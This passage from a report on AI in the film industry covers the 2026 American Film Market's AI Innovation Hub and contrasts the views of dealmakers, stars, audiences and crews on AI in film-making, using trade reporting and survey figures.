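The next big market took place in Los Angeles from 10 to 15 November, and its organisers made more room for AI. Fuster (2026) reported in August, in *American Film Market Expands Century City Campus With Marché du Film Partnership*, that they would add a 15,000-square-foot venue across the street from the main market. The venue would centre on an "Innovation Hub" for AI start-ups and technology companies, which the organisers planned with Cannes Next, Esmiol's innovation programme.

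The deals sound more familiar. ProfiCinema's *AFM 2026* (2026), a Russian trade site's round-up, summarises them as multi-territory rights sales, purchases of properties to remake, and sales of independent films. As at Cannes, the only identifiable growth in AI was in the space for AI vendors.

Independent film-makers in the same city were still uneasy. Matz (2026) wrote in *Industry Shifts* that a session at an October forum had addressed a "brewing" concern about whether AI was taking over.

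### What dealmakers and stars were each asked

TheWrap used remarks by Jackson, Moore and Aronofsky as evidence that fear of AI was fading, which suggests that opinion at Cannes did not divide simply between dealmakers who liked AI and stars who hated it.

The two groups were also answering different questions. Journalists asked stars what they thought of AI in film-making, often at a press conference or an event in their honour, and the stars talked about art. People at the market wanted to know whether AI would lower a film's budget or help to sell it. Rogen was defending writing and Sanderson was predicting lower costs, so their views were compatible.

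Dealmakers and stars also had different things to lose. A distributor who buys an AI film may lose the guarantee if audiences stay away, while an actor can lose both work and control of their likeness. Stars are better protected than most actors, and mainly risk their popularity by speaking about AI. Del Toro got a rapturous reception for swearing at AI, and Fincher got weeks of abuse for defending it, so a star who privately finds it useful has good reason to say nothing.

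Dealmakers and stars mostly agreed that AI shouldn't do the writing. Rogen doesn't want it to write scripts, the people Follows met wouldn't discuss it as an author, and British crews want it kept out of creative work. Audiences seem to feel the same way. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* reports that Americans who were comfortable with AI sound effects outnumbered those who weren't by 11 percentage points. The margin was 10 points for visual effects and only 2 for dubbing. A distributor who doesn't share Rogen's love of writing might still turn down an AI screenplay if they suspect audiences would object to it.

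Dealmakers and stars were further apart on jobs. Reporters at Cannes quoted directors, actors and vendors about AI, but hardly any crew, who had the most at stake. In Los Angeles, production jobs fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. The fall began before most of these tools were useful, so AI can't be the main cause, but it has left crews with little work to spare. Their union, IATSE, accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as they don't lose their jobs to it. Producers who want AI to reduce budgets will find that condition hard to meet, because wages make up much of a film's budget.
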